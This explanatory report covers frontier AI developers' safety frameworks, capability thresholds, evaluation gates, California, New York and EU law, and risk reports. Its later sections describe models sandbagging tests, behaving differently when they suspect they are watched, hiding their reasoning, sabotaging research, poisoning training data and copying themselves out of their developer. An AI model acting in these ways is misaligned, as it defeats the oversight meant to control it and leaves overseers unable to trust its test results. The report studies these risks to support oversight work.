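# How frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk in practice: testing, security, incident response and governance

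## What frontier AI developers do to manage catastrophic risk

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots and coding agents. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, a growing number have published policies on how they plan to keep their models from contributing to a catastrophe, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of that practice legally required. The work consists mostly of testing models for dangerous abilities, limiting what users can get out of them, protecting them from theft, and deciding whether to go ahead based on the evidence.

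California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines frontier developers by the computing power they use. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) contains the bill's text, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take about three years to reach that number. Frontier developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year are "large frontier developers" and carry most of the duties. In ordinary use, "frontier developer" refers more loosely to companies with the most capable models, such as OpenAI.

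### Which harms count as catastrophic

Developers worry mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its first weapons threshold at models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon. A higher threshold covers models that could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists in designing a new weapon of this kind. Developers also fear that a model will find and exploit software flaws, including in critical systems, at a scale no human team could match. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

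The lists differ between companies. OpenAI adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, though it calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to help more than testing beforehand. Anthropic adds the automation of AI research, reasoning that much faster progress could quickly bring on all the other threats. Its current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version covered cyber operations, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

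There is also no settled threshold for how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures are close to those in California's SB 53, but the law counts serious injuries along with deaths. It also covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

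Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" without a figure. It says it uses the words in their plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, the company says the new weapons that concern it are those whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19.

The difference matters when two companies each describe their catastrophic risk as low. A model that wrecked $2 billion worth of industrial equipment but killed nobody would exceed OpenAI's figure, but would probably not be catastrophic in the plain sense Anthropic uses. A long run of smaller incidents that slowly destabilised a financial system might meet Anthropic's definition without reaching OpenAI's figures, although OpenAI introduces those figures with the word "including", so its definition could cover other harms. Anthropic deals with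 the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. OpenAI warns that its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently from its newer one.

### One model, from training to release

As OpenAI and Anthropic describe their practices, work on a model's risks starts before the model exists. Staff write threat models, which are concrete accounts of how someone could use an AI system to do severe harm, or how a system could do it unprompted. From these they derive capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Testing can begin during training. Security also begins by then, because anyone who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. OpenAI's listed controls on access to the weights include encryption, detailed logging and approval by more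 than one person.

The company's own engineers then start using the model, often well before the public can. During this internal deployment, no customer can misuse the model, so attention moves to what it might do with access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic is concerned that a model used inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence that staff use to judge its safety. It recommends that the whole industry adopt measures including monitoring, code review and limits on what a model can access. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks of this kind, or risks from automated research, that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed publicly, it commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower, applying to internal models only "in some cases",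 where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

Developers do not release a model until staff have run certain tests and judged the results, a step called an evaluation gate. OpenAI first runs a set of tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, and it decides in advance which scores would cause concern. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold. Because a high score does not prove that it has, staff follow up with slower methods, such as having human experts try to draw out harmful behaviour. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and techniques may reveal more later. It also reports having treated some models as over a threshold because it could not rule this out.

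OpenAI bases its release decision on residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. If that risk is too high, the company commits not to release the model until further safeguards reduce it. However, it gives no figure for "too high", and it describes its finding on whether a model has reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment". This is probably unavoidable at present, but it leaves much to the discretion of the people making the decision.

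Once the model is public, its safeguards include automated filters on requests and answers, looser limits for vetted customers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and investigators who look into suspicious use. An incident response plan covers the cases where these fail. Developers also continue to assess risk. Every six months OpenAI considers whether its report on its most capable models needs an update, while Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report on all its released models and on the internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has covered before.

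### Safety frameworks and their history

A company sets out this procedure in its safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first RSP that September. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

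The twelve policies are only loosely similar. All of them describe safeguards on released models and some form of accountability. Nine define capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven state an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Cohere and NVIDIA put more weight on harms specific to a field of use, such as insecure code, than on catastrophe. METR compared documents, so its counts show which companies have written down a halting condition, but not how demanding the condition is or whether anyone would act on it.

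Developers also change their frameworks, sometimes including the central promise. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This argument has some merit, but it means the company no longer promises unconditionally to meet the most demanding standards in the document. METR's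 comparison used version 2.2, so it predates the change.

### What the law now requires

Developers first wrote frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires the largest ones to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill (the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a framework. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in those assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office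 within a legal deadline. The law also protects whistleblowers and provides for civil penalties.

California law requires developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards but lets them decide what those should be. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as a bargain in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. They consider the checking less developed, and argue that California must build its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

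It therefore matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and meets statutory requirements through other documents. The duty to comply with one's own framework probably does not cover everything in the Preparedness Framework or the RSP. A broader rule in SB 53 does apply to both documents. It prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

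Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 27 March 2026, but its duties do not start until 1 January 2027. Large developers will then have to publish and follow frameworks, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Most of the final amendments bring the act into line with SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, identifies one clear departure, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules.

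In the European Union, the AI Act is binding, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, who must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. For models that predate the rules, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's AI Office can now demand information, require access to a model for testing, order safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and ask a provider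 to withdraw a model from the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that an EU proposal to postpone other parts of the act does not directly affect these powers.

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). California officials, by contrast, recommended in November that the state set its own baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's life and gain the authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not legally binding.

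### Commitments, self-reports and outside confirmation

Almost everything the public knows about these measures comes from the companies that take them, in forms that are easy to confuse with one another.

A commitment is a statement about what a developer will do in the future. For example, Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. This is an unusually good commitment because anyone can check whether the reports come out on schedule, though a report published on time may still be of poor quality.

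A self-report is a company's description of what it already does. OpenAI, for example, writes, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means it runs models in isolated environments and limits their outgoing network connections unless someone decides otherwise. The statement may well be accurate, but an outsider cannot tell from it how often staff override the default or whether the isolation has held. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. A court has yet to weigh this accusation, which confirms nothing by itself.

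METR's comparison independently confirms that twelve frameworks exist and what they contain, but not whether developers follow them. The European Commission provides some evidence of practice. After a year in which its AI Office received information from developers and questioned them about compliance, the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers "have signed and are implementing" the Code. The regulator's access to company information makes this stronger evidence than a company's own website. However, the Commission names no developer or particular safeguard, so its statement cannot establish whether OpenAI's sandboxes are closed.

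## Capability thresholds and the tests that trigger action

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It has no effect until someone tests for it. These tests, called evaluations, measure how close a model is to the threshold. At an evaluation gate, work waits until staff have run the tests and judged the results. Gates can apply to training and internal use as well as to release.

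A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which is only part of the risk it poses. The rest depends on who can use the model, what they want to do and how well the safeguards hold. A risk threshold would limit the risk itself, for example by barring any release that adds more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish nothing so definite, and refer instead to risk that is "acceptable" or that safeguards "sufficiently minimize". Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches no capability threshold counts as acceptable to release. A model that does reach one can still be released if the company judges that safeguards, a limited release or other factors have reduced the remaining risk enough.

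A model can therefore be over a capability threshold while the risk stays low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July 2026 posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed its threshold for AI research by then. METR describes that threshold as an early warning, so models should cross it well before the danger becomes serious.

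### A gate, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a gate in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

OpenAI first decides which abilities to track. An ability must have a plausible path to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and tests must be able to track it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet these conditions. Nuclear weapons remain a subject for research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons has five stages, from the first idea to release, and experts write test questions for each.

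Staff use proxy tests, which measure something related to the dangerous capability, because nobody can ethically give novices a model and see whether they make a weapon. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. Setting this score in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result shortly before a launch. A common proxy for hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was now planning as though each new model could reach its High level.

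A test score means little unless the testers have tried hard to get a high one. This effort is called elicitation, and OpenAI wants it to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Staff use the model's highest settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and let it work through many steps. They also test a version that almost never refuses the test's requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also retrain the model, because attackers could do the same.

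If the results are unclear, human experts do a slower assessment, which OpenAI calls a deep dive. Deep dives can include costly studies in a biology laboratory, and not every model gets one.

All of this goes into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It may also consider how good the tests were, so the pre-set score is only the starting point for its decision.

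Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release and strong security during development. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, so the framework required it to halt further development at Critical until it had.

Google DeepMind adds a margin at the proxy stage by setting "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies it more closely and prepares a response plan. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the dangerous level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was a poor guess, but a company in a hurry could use the same provision to dismiss a warning.

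### What a low score can rule out

A test may measure a skill that is necessary for a dangerous ability but not sufficient for it. For example, if guiding a novice through making a weapon requires the ability to solve certain laboratory problems, then failing to solve them rules out the dangerous ability, but a model that solves them might still fail at the larger task, perhaps because it loses track of a long project or cannot tell what the novice is doing wrong.

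Failing a proxy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold, and that 95% of models over the threshold would pass the test, as would 60% of models below it. If the model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%. As models improve, almost all of them pass, including those still below the threshold, and the test stops being informative. This seems to be happening to tests of AI research skill, which METR staff describe as increasingly hard to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

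A low score may also reflect poor prompts or the wrong tools rather than a lack of ability, and someone may find a better method a month after release. OpenAI therefore treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. A lower bound cannot show that an ability is absent, so ruling out a threshold in practice requires a score so low that foreseeable improvements in technique would not close the gap.

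Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold buffer and set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. The company dropped both rules in October 2024. It explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the science of evaluation is too immature to set a precise buffer. That is probably true, but without a fixed figure, the size of the buffer is now also a matter of judgement.

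### Where the three companies draw their lines

The table paraphrases the main thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated April 2026. Version 3.1 is the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
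| Chemical and biological weapons | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Higher: a substitute for scarce world-leading experts in designing new weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat unaided | Tracked: help that creates a material risk of significant harm. Critical: help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
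| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does this unaided for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed because of AI | High: like giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace any team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |

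The weapons rows look similar, except that Google DeepMind's wording includes "expected harm". Staff cannot judge expected harm from a model's abilities alone, because it also depends on how many people would attempt an attack. The capability threshold therefore includes part of a risk estimate.

The companies also measure the extra help a model gives against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher weapons threshold, uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the comparison from getting easier as people get used to stronger models.

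OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a second scale, with three tiers. For weapons and cyberattacks, Tier 1 is roughly what public sources already offer, while Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical. The main addition is a set of tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. It is hard to see how ordinary testing could confidently place a model in that tier.

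Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes closest to being numerical. The policy explains it with an example in which a developer normally uses 3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of computing 3 times as productive. Together these increase effective scale 3 × 3 = 9 times a year. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective scale would then grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

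This is a demanding standard. If computing power still only triples in the year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

The rate of progress must be twice both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Since July 2026 the policy has made clear that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

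### Four decisions near a threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, its stronger set of deployment and security safeguards, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had passed its weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The policy did not provide for a model that was close to a threshold and might or might not have passed it, so Anthropic had to treat Opus 4 as if it had. It also had to carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need still stronger safeguards. Deployment rules ought to handle uncertainty this way, although it helped that Anthropic was able to put the required safeguards in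 place.

By February 2026, the AI research threshold was the difficult one. Anthropic found that ruling it out for Claude Opus 4.6 depended increasingly on subjective judgement. Its first risk report, published that month, drew on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of this evidence was not public. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions, and said it is generally hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been correct, but a staff survey is weak evidence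 for clearing a model when the staff work for the company that wants to use it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been at the High level. OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

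The 2025 framework went further than this for models at Critical, calling for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework describes treating models as over a threshold "out of an abundance of caution" when the company cannot rule out that they have reached it. This weakens any reply that failing to rule out a level is different from reaching it. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. The company also said that day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. A model may therefore have reached the company's highest threshold before the rules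 for that level were ready.

In November 2026, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a summary by the Swedish news site Techkoll (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026). Anthropic's filings, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), support the main point. An earlier version of the prospectus warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research, and on 10 November the company stated that it had met it. It based this on forecasts for future models and on how fast its work was advancing, not on anything it had seen in current models.

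The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card was describing only that model, while the filing was making a forecast. The filing does not identify the future models or give the expected speed-up.

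Under the policy, an "activated" threshold brings in planned measures, such as comprehensive logging of AI development, and makes outside review mandatory for heavily redacted risk reports on models that meet the threshold. It does not by itself require a pause.

The evidence is close on whether the pace of progress had already doubled. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted version. On the policy's illustrative baseline, that would mean about 76-fold progress a year, against a threshold of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic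 had by now crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

Based on those findings, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. With the same illustrative baseline, this would be anything from about 17 to 729 times a year. Nobody can yet measure progress well enough to say on which day a company crosses a threshold of exactly 2.

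### Objections to thresholds and tests

Critics complain that the thresholds are vague. The thresholds rely heavily on words like "significantly" and "meaningful", and the company that wants to release the model decides what those words mean. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest revision, welcomes several changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic responds that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or trigger action too early, and that the best tests change often.

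The history of the AI research threshold partly supports Anthropic. This threshold is the most numerical of the company's thresholds, yet Anthropic revised it in April and again in July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even a numerical threshold leaves room for discretion if staff have to choose how to measure progress and what to compare it with. However, revising a threshold as models approach it invites suspicion. Outsiders could reduce that suspicion by checking the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

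The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less definite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Under the old trigger, crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards meant a pause. The change makes the vagueness matter more, because even readers who know that a model has crossed a threshold can no longer infer what Anthropic will do.

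Developers may also rush their tests. Anthropic once required comprehensive assessments every three months, but found that this led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. In 2024 it moved to six months, or sooner if effective computing power had grown fourfold. Development has since sped up. If Anthropic now moves about twice as fast as a year ago, as AP reported, six months brings roughly as much progress as a year did then. Under the current policy, the company produces risk reports periodically rather than with each release, although a significantly more capable public model requires its own analysis.

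Outside testers also work under time pressure. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release. It ran a few tests itself but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR called its assessment preliminary.

Because time is short, OpenAI runs quick automated tests on every covered model and saves the slow studies for doubtful cases. Google DeepMind relies on the margin built into its alert thresholds, and may test more often if progress outruns that margin. Both approaches are sensible, but they work only while the quick tests can still distinguish between models, because once nearly every model passes, every case is doubtful and needs the slow studies.

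The hardest problem to fix is that a model may suspect it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model deliberately does badly, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, its low scores are not good evidence that it lacks a capability. Better prompts or tools may not help, because the model is withholding an ability it already has. OpenAI's framework requires staff either to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The second option is safer, but a company that used it often would have trouble ruling out dangerous capabilities.

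Google DeepMind tracks whether models can discover details of their situation and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches that level, the company periodically assesses the risk from misaligned behaviour. For AI research capabilities, it can also go beyond tests and check whether its own research is speeding up. A model would find it much harder to distort the pace of a whole company's research than its own test score. But this evidence arrives late. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred.

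## From test results to a decision: risk reports and safety cases

A company cannot decide whether to go ahead from a test result alone, even an accurate one. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that it called Model 2, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes two of its scores. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On an overall index of capability it was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz takes to be about a month of progress. Neither score measures how much harm the model could do in the internal work Anthropic kept it for.

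The decision depends on residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. Test scores are only part of the estimate of that risk, and the rest has to be argued for.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card describes one model at release, mostly by reporting test results and describing its safeguards. In a risk report, a developer makes a case for how much risk its models pose as of a certain date and whether it is right to continue. Anthropic acknowledges that the two share much of their content. The risk report adds an overall assessment, and it can cover models the company has never released, which may have no system card.

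A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for using them in AI too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be "defensible", meaning that it holds up when challenged. A safety case covers only its stated use, so an argument that a model is safe to answer customers' questions would not cover letting the same model run experiments unattended inside the company.

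A safety case fails if it concludes that the risk is high, but a risk report can reach that conclusion and still be a good report. In practice the two overlap. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August 2026 report is structured much like a safety case, with numbered claims that together support a conclusion.

Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report before it made these reports a requirement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer would reject, at "very low, but not fully negligible". Outsiders can write risk reports too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part in the assessment.

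### What Anthropic requires of its reports

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy lists what goes into a risk report. Anthropic has to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess and describe the threat model for each. It presents the evidence on every covered model, including test results and observed behaviour, and describes the safeguards and how well they work. It uses this information to estimate the "remaining absolute risk" of each threat, which is the residual risk with no discount for what other companies do. It also states whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, gives an overall risk rating, and explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

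In the last step, the company weighs the risks against the benefits. The policy sets no numerical limit on risk above which the company must decide not to proceed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report.

Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months, and each covers the company's models up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic published the August report on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July, exactly 30 days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if a new internal model is significantly riskier.

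One such analysis covered Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Such a warning is more useful than the rating because it shows which way the risk is moving and what would have to change.

A report must also review the previous one. Anthropic has to describe noteworthy cases where its safeguards departed from what it had said, and reconsider decisions it made in the meantime to use new models internally. In August this review revealed a serious lapse. The Next Web reported that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, including when staff wrote the February report. Anthropic downgraded that report's verdict on the risk. A careful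 argument about residual risk can therefore be wrong simply because a safeguard is not switched on. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the lapse, since outsiders would have had little chance of finding it.

Under the policy, a risk report does not block a release, and Anthropic can release a model between reports as long as it publishes the separate analysis where one is due. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the lack of a gate before release the most important omission from the February version of the policy. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot, sees this as an advantage because staff are more likely to write candidly if a bad finding does not automatically stop a launch. Both points seem right. The August report is unusually frank, but readers still cannot infer from it what Anthropic would have done if the findings had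 been worse.

### The misalignment argument of August 2026

The August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In the misalignment part, which has the most explicit structure, Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, plant flaws in code, corrupt the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

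Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether the company has reason to think it exists (known or unknown) and by how widely it shows up. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of situations, so tests should normally bring it out. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown severe misalignment that depends on context. For each part,

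risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm the safeguards fail to stop.

This is only bookkeeping, as Mowshowitz points out, and nobody can measure the terms directly. Anthropic supports its estimates of them with eight claims.

**The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.** A model with such capabilities could plan and carry out something harmful without leaving visible signs. Anthropic's evidence comes from tests in which models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave. But a model that is good at hiding things might also hide that ability during testing, and Anthropic admits that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It also disclosed that it had exposed models'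 written reasoning to grading during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that graders score highly.

Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail along with this one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a model has severe misalignment nobody knows about, and that safeguards would fail to stop 20% of the resulting harm. Multiplying the two gives 1%. If the model were good at hiding, both figures would rise, perhaps to 30% and 80%, and the product would be 24%. An argument with many steps can seem to have many independent protections when most depend on the same assumption.

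**Claim 2 is that expected harm from known misalignment is low.** Anthropic has seen its models do things they should not, but says these actions either served some goal the model was working towards or were not systematic, so they do not look like parts of a plan. Mowshowitz accepts the claim for catastrophic harm but suspects that Anthropic makes too much of this evidence. The events at OpenAI that summer give him some support. He describes most of the damage there, including damage to the company's training process, as incidental, so a model may be able to do serious harm without a plan against its developer.

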